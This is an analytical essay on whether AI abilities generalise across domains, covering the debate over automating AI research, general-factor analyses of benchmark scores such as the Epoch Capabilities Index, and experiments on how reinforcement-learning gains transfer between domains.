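An opponent could first ask what counts as practising the same thing. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz reads Patel as believing that AI learns to do something only from verifiable examples of it. Mowshowitz rejects this even for current systems, and a commenter on his review asks which examples taught those systems everything they can already do. If they combined simpler skills, then a system might also build a negotiator's skill from simpler parts, and the premise rules out little. If the examples have to match the finished skill, the premise seems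 false of current systems. Reed needs a version between these, but he doesn't say how close the practice has to be to the finished skill.

Greenblatt suggests that systems could also practise learning quickly. A company could build many different environments in which a system must work out an unfamiliar situation with limited resources, and in which its mistakes have consequences. Such a system would arrive at the chipmaker TSMC knowing little about the job and would learn it there. Greenblatt sees the beginnings of this in how models handle large code bases. He estimates that a current model can understand a code base in an hour roughly as well as a person does after a few weeks, whereas models from about two years earlier could perhaps match a person's first day. The current model still falls well short of someone who has worked on the code for two years.

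Reed anticipated this argument, and asks how automated researchers would judge one learning algorithm against another without a varied set of real problems to test them on. The evidence from code bases doesn't answer his question, because he exempts code from his claim. Patel has a similar intuition about people. He says a brilliant graduate put in charge of negotiating with Iran would not know what to do. Greenblatt responds by asking how long the graduate has had to learn. It is still disputed whether the environments companies can build are varied enough to teach AI to learn quickly in general, and neither of them has a measurement of that.

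Reed grants, at least for the sake of argument, that AI systems will automate AI R&D, so his thesis is compatible with Greenblatt's forecast for research itself. But it does apply to one part of research, because the final test of a post-training method is whether people outside the datacentre find the new model useful. Patel made the same point with GPT-4.5, whose weaknesses OpenAI learnt of by finishing the model and trying it out. He wondered how an automated researcher would know that its successor had become good at running a business.

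### Research that nobody knows how to train for

Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open Tülu 3 models, replied to the *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025 with *State of play of AI progress*, published in his newsletter, Interconnects. He argued that current AI is broad, meaning it is getting better at many tasks rather than becoming superhuman at a few. The systems that went furthest beyond people, such as DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, trained in a setting where the game was the entire world. In his view, AI research and software engineering are not closed in that way, and they give too weak a training signal for their complexity.

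But Lambert credits this breadth to deliberate effort rather than transfer, writing that researchers solve domains "when we focus on them, not really by accident". A popular benchmark becomes a training goal as soon as it appears. Companies can't train on the test itself, so they pay thousands to millions of dollars for new data that looks almost identical. Rising scores on many benchmarks may therefore come from many separate efforts. Lambert does allow that skills sometimes spread. In the Tülu 3 project, training on a small set of artificial examples of following instructions also improved the model's mathematics and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find, and a company can't rely on such luck.

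In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026), Lambert accepts that AI is already automating engineering and will next automate basic model research, including the choice of designs and settings. But he objects that the research an agent can automate is too narrow. An agent does well when it has one number to improve. Lambert considers this very different from the skill of the best researchers, who make many ideas work together while watching many numbers. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially when the model must not get worse at other things.

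This gap may be smaller than he suggests. A developer can build an environment with twenty metrics and penalise any that fall. It is harder to build one that teaches a model which metrics users will care about, or when to ignore them all and try something odd. Lambert made the same point in his earlier essay, arguing that nobody first trained GPT-3 by optimising a narrow score. He also mentions AutoML, the automated search for model designs, which excited researchers during his doctorate, between 2017 and 2022, but never changed his job. That precedent doesn't prove much, since he expects language models to do more than AutoML did.

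Daniel Paleka, an AI researcher, reached a similar view in 2025 by dividing a research project into tasks. In *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration*, he wrote that a large project contains much "dark matter" that fits no category. He added that research depends on taste and on coming up with ideas, and that nobody really knows how to train for these. He expects companies to try anyway, by applying RL to the whole cycle from idea to code to experiment to result. But the result arrives long after the idea, and there are few results to learn from.

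Paleka contrasts this with the research work that companies can train on now, such as turning instructions into code, guessing what a researcher meant, running experiments, looking for bugs, spotting odd data and flagging runs that go wrong. These tasks take up a lot of researchers' time and yield many scored examples. People also do them at a keyboard, so a company can record its own staff and train a model to imitate them. A system that did only these things would shorten every researcher's feedback loop. Paleka therefore thinks tests of whether AI can do research alone give a poor idea of how quickly a company is speeding up.

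The best answer to Lambert on taste is a reader's long reply beneath his 2025 essay in Interconnects. Besides rewarding a model for research insights that work, as Greenblatt suggests, the reader proposed training it to forecast the results of training runs. Forecasting suits reinforcement learning well, because companies have a stock of past runs and each run has a definite result. It would teach a model to recognise other people's promising experiments, but it wouldn't obviously teach the model to think of its own.

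The habit of measuring what is easy to score also limits the evidence. According to Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the many evaluations in which agents now make progress on AI research cover only narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify. These evaluations would not reveal a gap between an agent's execution and its taste.

### What unevenness they expect

Wei predicts a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much smarter at verifiable tasks than at others. He doesn't say how weak AI will be at the others, so his prediction would hold whether it matched good researchers at those tasks or was useless at them.

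Patel expects AI systems to become very capable wherever a clear score exists. He doubts their ability to develop new theories, to find the right experiment when a large run goes wrong, and above all to do jobs that depend on experience nobody has recorded. But he is not firmly committed to the view that AI will remain narrowly specialised. After the interview, he wrote that Greenblatt had made "a pretty good case" that automated AI R&D could bring a very large jump in progress within a year.

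Reed argues that AI advances fastest in AI research and coding, and lags in most of the economy until systems work there. He expects this unevenness to last longer than people think, even after they allow for their tendency to underestimate how long it will last.

Lambert sees AI ability as uneven within research itself. He described the agents of 2026 as feeling like a cross between a genius and a five-year-old, and expected people to keep the work that depends on intuition and managing complexity for at least a few years. He holds this view loosely. By September 2026 he was calling his position moderate in *Where I stand on RSI*, and he introduced *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, a podcast he recorded that month, by stressing how uncertain both speakers were.

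Paleka's forecast depends least on any limit to what AI can learn. In *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025), he argued that models improved broadly between 2019 and 2023 because developers trained them on ever more of the internet. Since then, developers have gone back to improving chosen skills with selected data and RL environments, and the skill they want most is AI research. He therefore expects fairly steady progress in AI research, while teachers and fiction writers see little change for a time and then a great deal at once. He thinks RL will probably generalise somewhat further at some point, but not as broadly as internet training did, because the remaining skills are less related to one another.

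## Do benchmark scores reflect one general ability?

Models that do well on mathematics benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them) tend to do well on coding and science benchmarks too. Some researchers explain this with a general factor, a single underlying quantity that accounts for much of the difference between models across many tests, but several other causes can produce the same pattern. If the factor were one real ability, anything that raised it would help with every subdomain of AI R&D, including those where nobody can score practice quickly. That would strongly support Greenblatt's broad profile and count against Paleka's view that reinforcement learning will generalise less broadly than internet training did.

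### Finding a general factor in a table of scores

Suppose that four invented models take four tests and get these percentages.

| Model | Mathematics | Science questions | Coding | Computer use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 29 | 45 | 35 | 16 |
| B | 27 | 51 | 49 | 38 |
| C | 49 | 73 | 47 | 36 |
| D | 55 | 71 | 69 | 50 |

A correlation of 1 between two tests means the models' scores on them rise and fall in exact proportion, and a correlation of 0 means no such relationship. In this table, mathematics and science questions correlate at 0.95, as do coding and computer use. The other four pairs have correlations between 0.68 and 0.73. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people's scores on very different mental tests are also positively correlated, and he proposed general intelligence as the reason.

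Principal component analysis (PCA) summarises such a table. It starts by standardising the scores as the jaggedness index does, but with the average and standard deviation of the four models instead of people's. Model D's 50 in computer use, for example, becomes about 1.23. Each column then has a variance of 1, so the four columns have a total variance of 4.

PCA then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. For this table, every test gets a weight of 0.5, and the sum has a variance of 3.36, or 84% of the total. If the four tests were unrelated, each component would account for only 25%. Because all the weights are positive, the component works as a general score, with A lowest at −2.46, then B at −0.82, C at 0.82 and D at 2.46.

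The next component must be uncorrelated with the general one. It adds the coding and computer use scores, subtracts the mathematics and science scores, and accounts for 13% of the variance. Model B scores high on it and Model C scores low, so they differ in their mix of strengths as well as in overall level. The last 3% comes from a small irregularity, like the noise real data would contain.

PCA would produce these numbers whether a single ability lay behind all four tests or the developers of C and D had worked hard on four separate skills. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) borrows psychology's distinction between psychometric *g*, a statistical regularity in test scores, and psychological *g*, a supposed capacity that causes it. Many psychologists accept the regularity but doubt that the capacity exists, since tests that draw on overlapping sets of smaller skills would correlate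 without it.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known general score for AI models is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI. It addresses a practical problem: benchmarks become too easy within months or years, so old and new models rarely take the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They give each model m one ability, C, and each benchmark b a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The expected score is

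score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1.5, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 82% and a model one unit below it 18%. With a slope of 3, the same two models should score 95% and 5%. A steep benchmark therefore separates models near its difficulty sharply, but models far above it should all score close to 100% and models far below it close to 0%.

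A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The shared curve allowed them to compare models that had no test in common. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, and Epoch AI currently fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. It requires scores on at least four benchmarks before it rates a model.

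The method assumes that each model has a single ability, so the fact that it produces an index number is not evidence that such an ability exists. Ho and colleagues say that the assumption is false and that they chose it for simplicity. The evidence for a single ability is how well the formula predicts scores. It accounted for an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. The index also closely tracked METR's time horizons, even though those come from a different set of tasks.

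Some of the formula's errors were systematic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises its models more for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks that combine text with images.

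Epoch AI warns that its general index may give highly specialised models low scores even if they are very capable in their own field. It now also calculates indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For example, a model with a general index of 155 and a mathematics index of 160 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general index of 160. The domain indices show where a model is relatively strong, but not how good it is by human standards.

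The size of the gaps between models also depends on the method. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of three models that score 27%, 50% and 88% on a benchmark. The S-curve puts the second model one unit above the first and the third three units above the first, but other curves would fit the data about as well and give different distances. The choice of benchmarks also affects the measure of "general" ability. Many of those introduced since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills that developers were then improving fastest, so adding them tilts the measure towards those skills.

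### How strongly the scores agree

Epoch AI also measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank models, ignoring the distances between scores. It included only benchmarks that shared at least five models with every other benchmark in the set, and gives their number as 17 in one place and 15 in another. The median rank correlation was 0.73 over all pairs, 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category (mathematics, coding, reasoning or everything else) and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Rankings therefore agreed almost as closely across categories as within them. Epoch AI takes this as a sign of a common factor behind AI capabilities.

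In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Burnham applied principal component analysis to the data behind the index. He kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and filled the gaps with estimates from the most similar models. The largest component accounted for about half the variance, and all its main weights were positive and of similar size. To see which components could be noise, he ran the same analysis on random data of the same shape. Only the largest component stood out clearly from the random data, and the second-largest was borderline.

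That borderline component gave positive weight to tests in which a model operates a computer, does office work or plays the factory-building game Factorio. Its largest negative weights were on video, visual puzzles and the hardest mathematics. Burnham first described it as measuring skill at agentic tasks combined with weakness in vision and perhaps mathematics, then named it "Claudiness" after a colleague told him it was simply Claude. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

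Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a factor that explains 75% of the variance, a larger share than Burnham's. They applied factor analysis, a relative of PCA that models only the variation the tests share, to the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks covering science, mathematics, code, following instructions, long documents and work with tools. Each test's loading, which is its correlation with the factor, was between 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, and 0.94 for a set of graduate-level science questions. The square of a loading gives the share of that test's variance that the factor explains, which is 59% for Humanity's Last Exam and 89% for the science questions.

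The share of variance that tests have in common depends on how many tests a study includes, how varied they are and how noisy the scores are. Ten popular tests of mostly written problems will share more variance than a collection that also includes video and Factorio. The difference between 75% and "about half" therefore doesn't show that the models in one study were more general than those in the other.

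*LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) analysed the answers of 4,272 models to 13,232 multiple-choice questions in 56 school and university subjects from MMLU, an older general-knowledge benchmark. The median correlation between two subjects was 0.916. The study also estimated an ability for each subject and a general ability that was as close as possible to all of them. The ranking of models in psychology, nutrition or prehistory was almost identical to the general ranking.

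Scores in quantitative subjects tracked general ability much less closely. The rank correlation was 0.44 for college mathematics and 0.85 for both abstract algebra and machine learning. When Xie and colleagues used a single ability to model all 56 subjects, 271 models fell by more than 1,000 places in the ranking. Ability therefore varied between subjects, including machine learning, even though the data had a very strong common factor. However, exam questions on machine learning are very different from research.

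This study is less conclusive than the number of models suggests. About 98% of them were community variants, which hobbyists and small groups had made by adjusting or merging a few base models. Variants of the same base model share most of their knowledge, so the high correlations may largely show that better base models have more knowledge of every subject. The study also cannot show whether the companies with the most advanced models have made their systems more specialised.

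### Release dates and model size

All these correlations may simply reflect when the models were released. A model from 2019 is worse at almost everything than a model from 2025, so any two tests that include both will rank them in the same order. Epoch AI makes this point about its own figures. Its data on METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). A fiction benchmark in the same collection covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those of other tests.

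Krakauer tried to remove the effect of release date. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, of which 19 had results on all five of his main benchmarks: general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, short programming problems and graduate-level science. The largest component accounted for 90% of the variance in scores. He then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and analysed only how far each model was above or below it. The largest component still accounted for 77% of the variance in these differences. A weaker general factor therefore remains among models of similar age.

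Krakauer's main claim is that this factor has been shrinking. He left out graduate-level science, which gave him 22 models with complete scores, and ran PCA separately on each of four periods.

| Period | Number of models | Share of variance in the largest component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
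| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

In his account, the share peaked when every company was following the same recipe of larger models and more data. It fell as companies began to specialise, and fell again with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This would support people who expect savants, because it suggests that abilities become less correlated once companies rely on more targeted training.

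The 64% figure is weak evidence because it rests on four models and four tests, which Krakauer says is too few for a statistical check. When he randomly shuffled the scores of seven models on four tests, the largest component explained at least 64% of the variance about one time in twenty. With only four models, this should happen by chance more often. Several of the tests had also become easy for leading models by then, so some of the remaining difference between those models' scores was probably noise.

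The earlier fall rests on more data, but still only seven models in each period. On the five main benchmarks, the share dropped from 92% in the year to March 2024 to 77% in the following six months. Krakauer argues that the drop must be real because models released so close together hardly differ by date. But the earlier period was twice as long, which leaves more room for a trend over time to raise the correlations. The fall began before the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so they can't have caused all of it.

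Krakauer finds further signs of specialisation by subtracting the general component and correlating what is left. Competition mathematics and graduate science remain positively correlated, as do school arithmetic and programming, while most other pairs become negatively correlated. He interprets the negative correlations as trade-offs, in which models gain one skill at the expense of another. But the subtraction itself produces much of this effect. If five tests have nearly equal weights, the remainders for each model must add up to about zero, so the average correlation between tests has to be close to −0.25. Krakauer's average was −0.24. The grouping into pairs may be real, but no second component in any of his analyses was larger than chance would produce.

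Models released in the same month also differ in size. In his Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed open models' scores on varied reasoning tasks. He concluded that the dominant factor in the scores was apparently a stand-in for the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. When he built a statistical model in which size affects several separate abilities, the dominant factor disappeared. This statistical model also predicted scores on held-out tasks better than the scaling models he compared it with.

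This is a different kind of generality from the one Greenblatt's argument depends on. Making a model larger and training it on more text may well improve many skills together, and Greenblatt suspects that research taste comes largely from this stage of training, but that doesn't mean practice on kernels would improve taste. Kearns's result also comes from open models whose sizes he knew, so it can't show how much of the difference between today's leading systems comes from size and how much from reinforcement learning.

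### What correlations between models leave out

A perfect general factor is compatible with a savant profile. Suppose that four successive models score 20, 40, 60 and 80 at writing kernels and 2, 4, 6 and 8 at choosing experiments, and that human experts score 50 on both. The correlation is exactly 1, and a single component accounts for all the variance, but the latest model is far better than the experts at writing kernels and far worse at choosing experiments. Correlations show whether models that are better at one task are also better at the other, but not how far the scores on either task are above or below the human level.

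Real tests show something similar, if less extreme. Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten models from 2025 three kinds of test that psychologists use on people. In one, the test-taker works out the missing piece of a visual pattern. People solve about 81% of these puzzles. GPT-5 solved 28%, and the best of the ten models, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, solved about half. The models' puzzle scores had almost no correlation (0.09) with their average scores on standard benchmarks. The sample is small and newer models may do better, but a benchmark collection without such puzzles would not have revealed this weakness.

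They also compared which versions of the tests were hard for people and which were hard for models. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had a pattern of difficulty similar to the human volunteers'. For the other eight models, the correlation was close to zero or negative. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* offers a general explanation. Human brains are much alike, and so are language models, so each group has its own common scale of ability, but the two scales are only loosely related. As an example, the essay suggests that a bat would rate human vision highly and human biosonar very poorly.

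An extension of Epoch AI's method from late August 2026 analyses models alongside human groups, from average adults to committees of experts, and scores each on four abilities instead of one. The scales correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long practical tasks done on a computer, and older question-answering tests. The four scales predicted held-back scores much better than a single scale did. The best models were ahead of every human group on the science scale, which mostly rewards broad recall, and had just about reached the level of a skilled generalist on long practical tasks. On abstract puzzles, they were probably better than the average person but worse than experts.

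These positions depend on strong assumptions because only 6% of the possible scores exist. The analysis assumes how the human groups should rank and that newer models in a family usually improve. Without these assumptions, repeated runs produced different scales. Even with both, four runs in ten placed the human groups differently. The conclusion that a single number cannot order both people and models is safer than any particular ranking.

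The benchmarks cover a narrower range of work than their number suggests. All ten in the factor analysis by Haznitrama and colleagues have reference answers or automatic checks. Epoch AI's index needs scores between 0 and 1, so it excludes benchmarks that rate models through head-to-head contests, such as WebDev Arena, where people choose the better of two websites. None of the benchmarks named in these studies tests whether a model can choose a good research direction.

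Both sides of the dispute expect models to do well on tasks that are easy to check. If Wei is right that verifiable tasks are the easiest to train on, leading companies will improve their models on all of them, and the scores will rise together. The general factor may then largely measure skill at checkable tasks. Greenblatt would expect that skill to extend to judgement about large experiments, and Patel would expect it to stop short of that, but the benchmarks include almost no tasks on which their predictions differ.

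### One ability or many skills improved together

Burnham describes two worlds that could produce the scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, each skill needs separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both, because a newer and better-funded model would beat an older one across the board.

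AI research has produced both narrow and general systems. DeepMind's AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Some years later, language models trained only to predict internet text began to beat specialised systems at one language task after another. For current models, Burnham leans slightly towards the view that a single general ability does not explain performance across tasks, partly because of a pattern he calls "Claudiness". Anthropic concentrated on coding and on letting models carry out tasks with tools, and its models became exceptional at these but not at advanced mathematics. That difference should have been hard to produce if one ability were responsible for everything.

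Burnham calls this only a bit of evidence. The component was barely distinguishable from noise, and his most typical Claude models date from 2024 and early 2025. A deep ability could also exist alongside specialisation. Two companies might raise the same general ability by the same amount and then add different skills on top. The shared component is much larger, which favours that reading, but it would also be large if many companies were pursuing the same long list of skills.

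He gives more weight to how companies spend. They buy large amounts of specialised training data, including RL environments for particular industries, which would make less sense if improvement in one field carried over easily to the others. This evidence isn't conclusive either, because a company might buy finance environments to add to a strong general ability, knowing that finance customers will pay for the last few points of reliability.

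If the contingent account is right, AI ability can still become very broad, but developers must invest in each area. Burnham expects general progress to continue for as long as growth and investment allow companies to work on everything at once. For AI R&D, the contingent account implies that further improvement in kernel work would do little to help systems choose experiments.

Burnham suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, with questions no model has seen, and checking whether scores on it follow the general component. If they did, that would suggest a common ability, although model size and release date could still explain the result. This is hard in practice because people outside the AI companies don't know what a model trained on, so they don't know what is unusual for it. Researchers may also notice such benchmarks mainly when leading models do badly on them,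 which would bias the sample against generality.

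## Does training in one domain improve others?

Benchmark scores don't show what causes broad improvement, but smaller experiments can help isolate the cause. Since 2025, several research groups have used RL to train open models, which anyone can download and retrain, on a single domain and tested them before and after on other domains. The controlled experiments use models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems, and nearly all the tests have answers that a program can check.

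### Mathematics, code and puzzles

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B model separately on mathematics, programming and logic puzzles. One starting point was the base model, which had been trained only to predict text. Training it on 10,000 mathematics problems raised its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 56.4% to 76.0%. Its average on two puzzle tests also rose, from 9.1% to 24.1%, without any puzzle training, but its average on two programming tests fell from 67.5% to 60.6%.

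The fall in the programming average is odd because both tests ask for short Python programs, yet HumanEval rose from 70.1% to 82.0% while MBPP fell from 64.8% to 39.2%. When Li and colleagues trained the model on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, its programming average dropped much lower, to 29.6%.

Training on knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which the solver works out who is lying, raised a base model's MATH500 score to 68.4%. Training the base model on programming instead lowered its score to 50.8%, but the same kind of training raised the score from 69.0% to 72.0% for a version that had already learnt to follow instructions. Li and colleagues examined the base model's answers and suggest that it had picked up the rigid format of the programming data, which made its answers to other questions hard for the grader to read. Its mathematical skill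 may therefore have fallen less than its score implies.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, ran a more complete version of the experiment. In each run, they trained a newer and smaller base model, Qwen3-4B, on 5,000 problems from one of four domains, with the same settings, and tested it on all four. The logic domain consists of knights-and-knaves problems, and the puzzle domain mixes 36 other kinds of puzzle. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

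| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Performance did not fall in any domain, and mathematics improved a great deal whatever the model was trained on. Logic and puzzles improved much less unless the model was trained on them. Yang and colleagues think the difference comes from the text used to train the model before reinforcement learning. That text probably contained plenty of mathematics and few puzzles, so training on any kind of reasoning could bring out existing mathematical ability.

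### Putting a number on transfer

A simple measure is the transfer ratio:

transfer ratio = gain on the untrained domain ÷ gain on the trained domain

For the model that Yang and colleagues trained on mathematics, the ratio is 0.35 for science (9.0 ÷ 25.7), 0.35 for logic and 0.15 for puzzles, averaging 0.28. The average ratio is 0.33 after training on science, 0.18 after logic and 0.62 after puzzles.

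Logic training has the lowest average ratio partly because it raised the logic score by 76.6 points, and a larger gain in the trained domain lowers the ratio for the same gain elsewhere. The ratio also counts a point on one test as equal to a point on another, though the two aren't equivalent.

A fairer comparison divides the gain from training on another domain by the direct gain, which comes from training on the tested domain itself. By this measure, logic training recovered 94% of the direct gain in mathematics (24.2 ÷ 25.7), but mathematics training recovered only 12% of the direct gain in logic. Transfer therefore depends heavily on its direction, which a single figure for "how well RL generalises" would hide.

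Both measures are affected by a problem with the starting scores. The science test is a set of hard multiple-choice questions with four options, so random guessing should score about 25%. The models began at around 10%, and the one trained on mathematics finished at 19.6%. Both scores are worse than guessing, so the models must have been failing at something other than science. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested the same base model with a different set-up. Before any training, it scored 43.4% on these questions and 71.6% on MATH500, where the models in the earlier experiment began between 36% and 42%.

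Base models often score below their ability because they don't put the answer where the grader looks for it. In an extreme case from *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a base model scored 13% on a mathematics test largely because it ignored the required answer format. Almost any training with an automatic grader teaches a model to finish its answer in the required format. Some of the transfer in the table is probably this formatting skill, which leading models learnt long ago.

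### When other skills get worse

Results are less encouraging for models that can already reason. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) took 18 open models trained with RL on disclosed data and compared each with the model it was made from, using 16 benchmarks covering mathematics, code, medicine, law, finance and fact-checking. On average, RL raised scores by 2.9 points in the domains it covered and lowered them by 3.2 points in others.

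Those averages are fragile. Eight of the 18 models got worse even in their own domains, and without the two largest gains the average in-domain change would be slightly negative. The two models behind those gains came from the same project, but outside their domain the 7-billion-parameter version lost 23 points and the 14-billion-parameter version gained 24.

Their controlled experiment is more informative. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learnt to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger system, and trained copies of it, each on 40,000 problems from a single domain. The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.1 points on mathematics and lost 1.8 points on the other two domains together, a transfer ratio of about −0.6. It improved at code but got worse at knowledge-heavy tasks in law, medicine and finance. The copy trained on code also got worse at those tasks.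 When they repeated the mathematics training on a different small model, Llama 3.2, it gained 6.5 points on mathematics and 1.4 points elsewhere, so the negative ratio doesn't hold for every model.

The copy trained on knowledge-heavy tasks improved at mathematics but got worse at knowledge-heavy tasks. Hu and colleagues argue that fields such as law and finance have no common way of reasoning, so practice in one doesn't prepare a model for another. A simpler explanation may be that these tasks depend on facts, and RL teaches a small model few new facts.

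*Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) reports that small Qwen models trained on mathematics kept or slightly improved their scores on general reasoning and code. But performance seems to suffer more on tasks that require a series of actions. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, a study from Meta, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in one of four simulated environments at a time, where it did household chores, shopped online, pushed a box around a grid or carried out laboratory procedures.

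Training on household chores raised the model's success at chores by 47 points, while its success at shopping fell from 34% to 15%. Liu and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a model that had first seen examples from three of the four environments. This time, success fell in all twelve combinations of a training environment and a different test environment.

How much damage training did depended on the environment, and surface resemblance between tasks didn't predict it. The laboratory tasks look like the household ones, with similar actions on different objects, but a model trained on the box puzzle kept more of its laboratory skill than one trained on chores. Training did the least damage in environments that required longer plans and gave the model more information to sort through.

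Liu and colleagues tested part of this explanation by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to the training descriptions. The model trained on shopping with these details succeeded at 25.8% of household tasks, compared with 17.0% when trained without them and 21.9% before training. They call their evidence indicative because it comes from only four environments. If the finding holds more widely, a company that wants broad skill should consider what a training environment requires the model to do as much as whether it resembles AI research.

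### From checkable answers to open-ended ones

The dispute over AI R&D depends on whether training on easy-to-verify tasks improves performance on hard-to-verify ones, and very few experiments test this. The law and medicine benchmarks that Hu and colleagues used don't, because a program can check the answers. The most direct test is by Yin and colleagues, who used ordinary chatbot requests as the hard-to-verify tasks.

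Chat answers have no reference solution, so developers usually train on them with scores from a reward model, a separate model trained on people's preferences. Yin and colleagues compared this method with training on checked answers. They used the same algorithm and number of prompts (5,000) throughout, and varied only the source of the prompts and the kind of score. The two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, measure how often a judging model prefers the tested model's answers to a reference model's. All figures are percentages.

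| Training of Qwen3-4B | MATH500 | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, answers checked by a program | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, answers scored by the reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat, answers scored by the reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Half mathematics and half chat, scored by the reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |

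Chat training produced 93% of the gain that mathematics training did on MATH500, and 98% on the coding benchmark HumanEval. Mathematics training, which used checked answers, produced 45% of the gain that chat training did on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, and 71% on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark. In a larger version of the model, with 8 billion parameters, mathematics training produced 43% and 59% of the gain on those two chat benchmarks.

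Some of these gains come from better reasoning, not better formatting. Yin and colleagues sorted errors on MATH500 into wrong reasoning and correct reasoning with a badly presented answer. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of answers to about 20%, while presentation errors stayed below 2%.

The results can be used to check two guesses from an online discussion about how far RL generalises. One participant guessed that a model would need about 3 to 10 times as many samples to learn a skill by practising a neighbouring task as by practising the skill itself, for example when learning to judge which of two proofs is clearer by solving more olympiad problems. Another guessed that performance on tasks without checkable answers improves less than 10% as much as performance on tasks with them.

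At low levels of skill, training on checkable questions from many subjects took about five times as many prompts as training on chat to reach a similar score on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2. Training on 1,000 chat prompts gave a score of 34.8, while 5,000 checkable questions gave 35.1 and 5,000 mathematics problems gave 29.9. However, the larger runs also involved more rounds of training.

At higher scores, the multiplier stops making sense. With 3,000 chat prompts, the score rose to 46.4. General-Reasoner-4B, built from the same base model, scored only 30.3 after training on 230,000 checkable questions from many subjects, 46 times as many as Yin and colleagues used. Its makers used a different recipe, so the comparison isn't exact, but training on checkable questions seems much more likely to level off at a lower score than to reach 46.4 more slowly.

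The second guess looks too low for these models, since mathematics training produced around half or more of the gain from direct training. It could still be right for stronger models. A base model that wins 4% of its comparisons is barely answering the question, so any training that teaches it to give a complete, relevant reply will help. Nobody knows what share of the last and hardest improvements would transfer.

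The scores come from a language model, which is a weakness when nobody can check the quality being scored. With a different judge, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, every score fell but the ranking stayed the same. Chat training still beat mathematics training by 21.9 to 8.9 on AlpacaEval 2. But the two judges could share a bias. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that ready-made AI judges consistently underrate expert human writing relative to fluent model prose. If the reward model and the judge both favour fluent prose, chat training would look better than it is.

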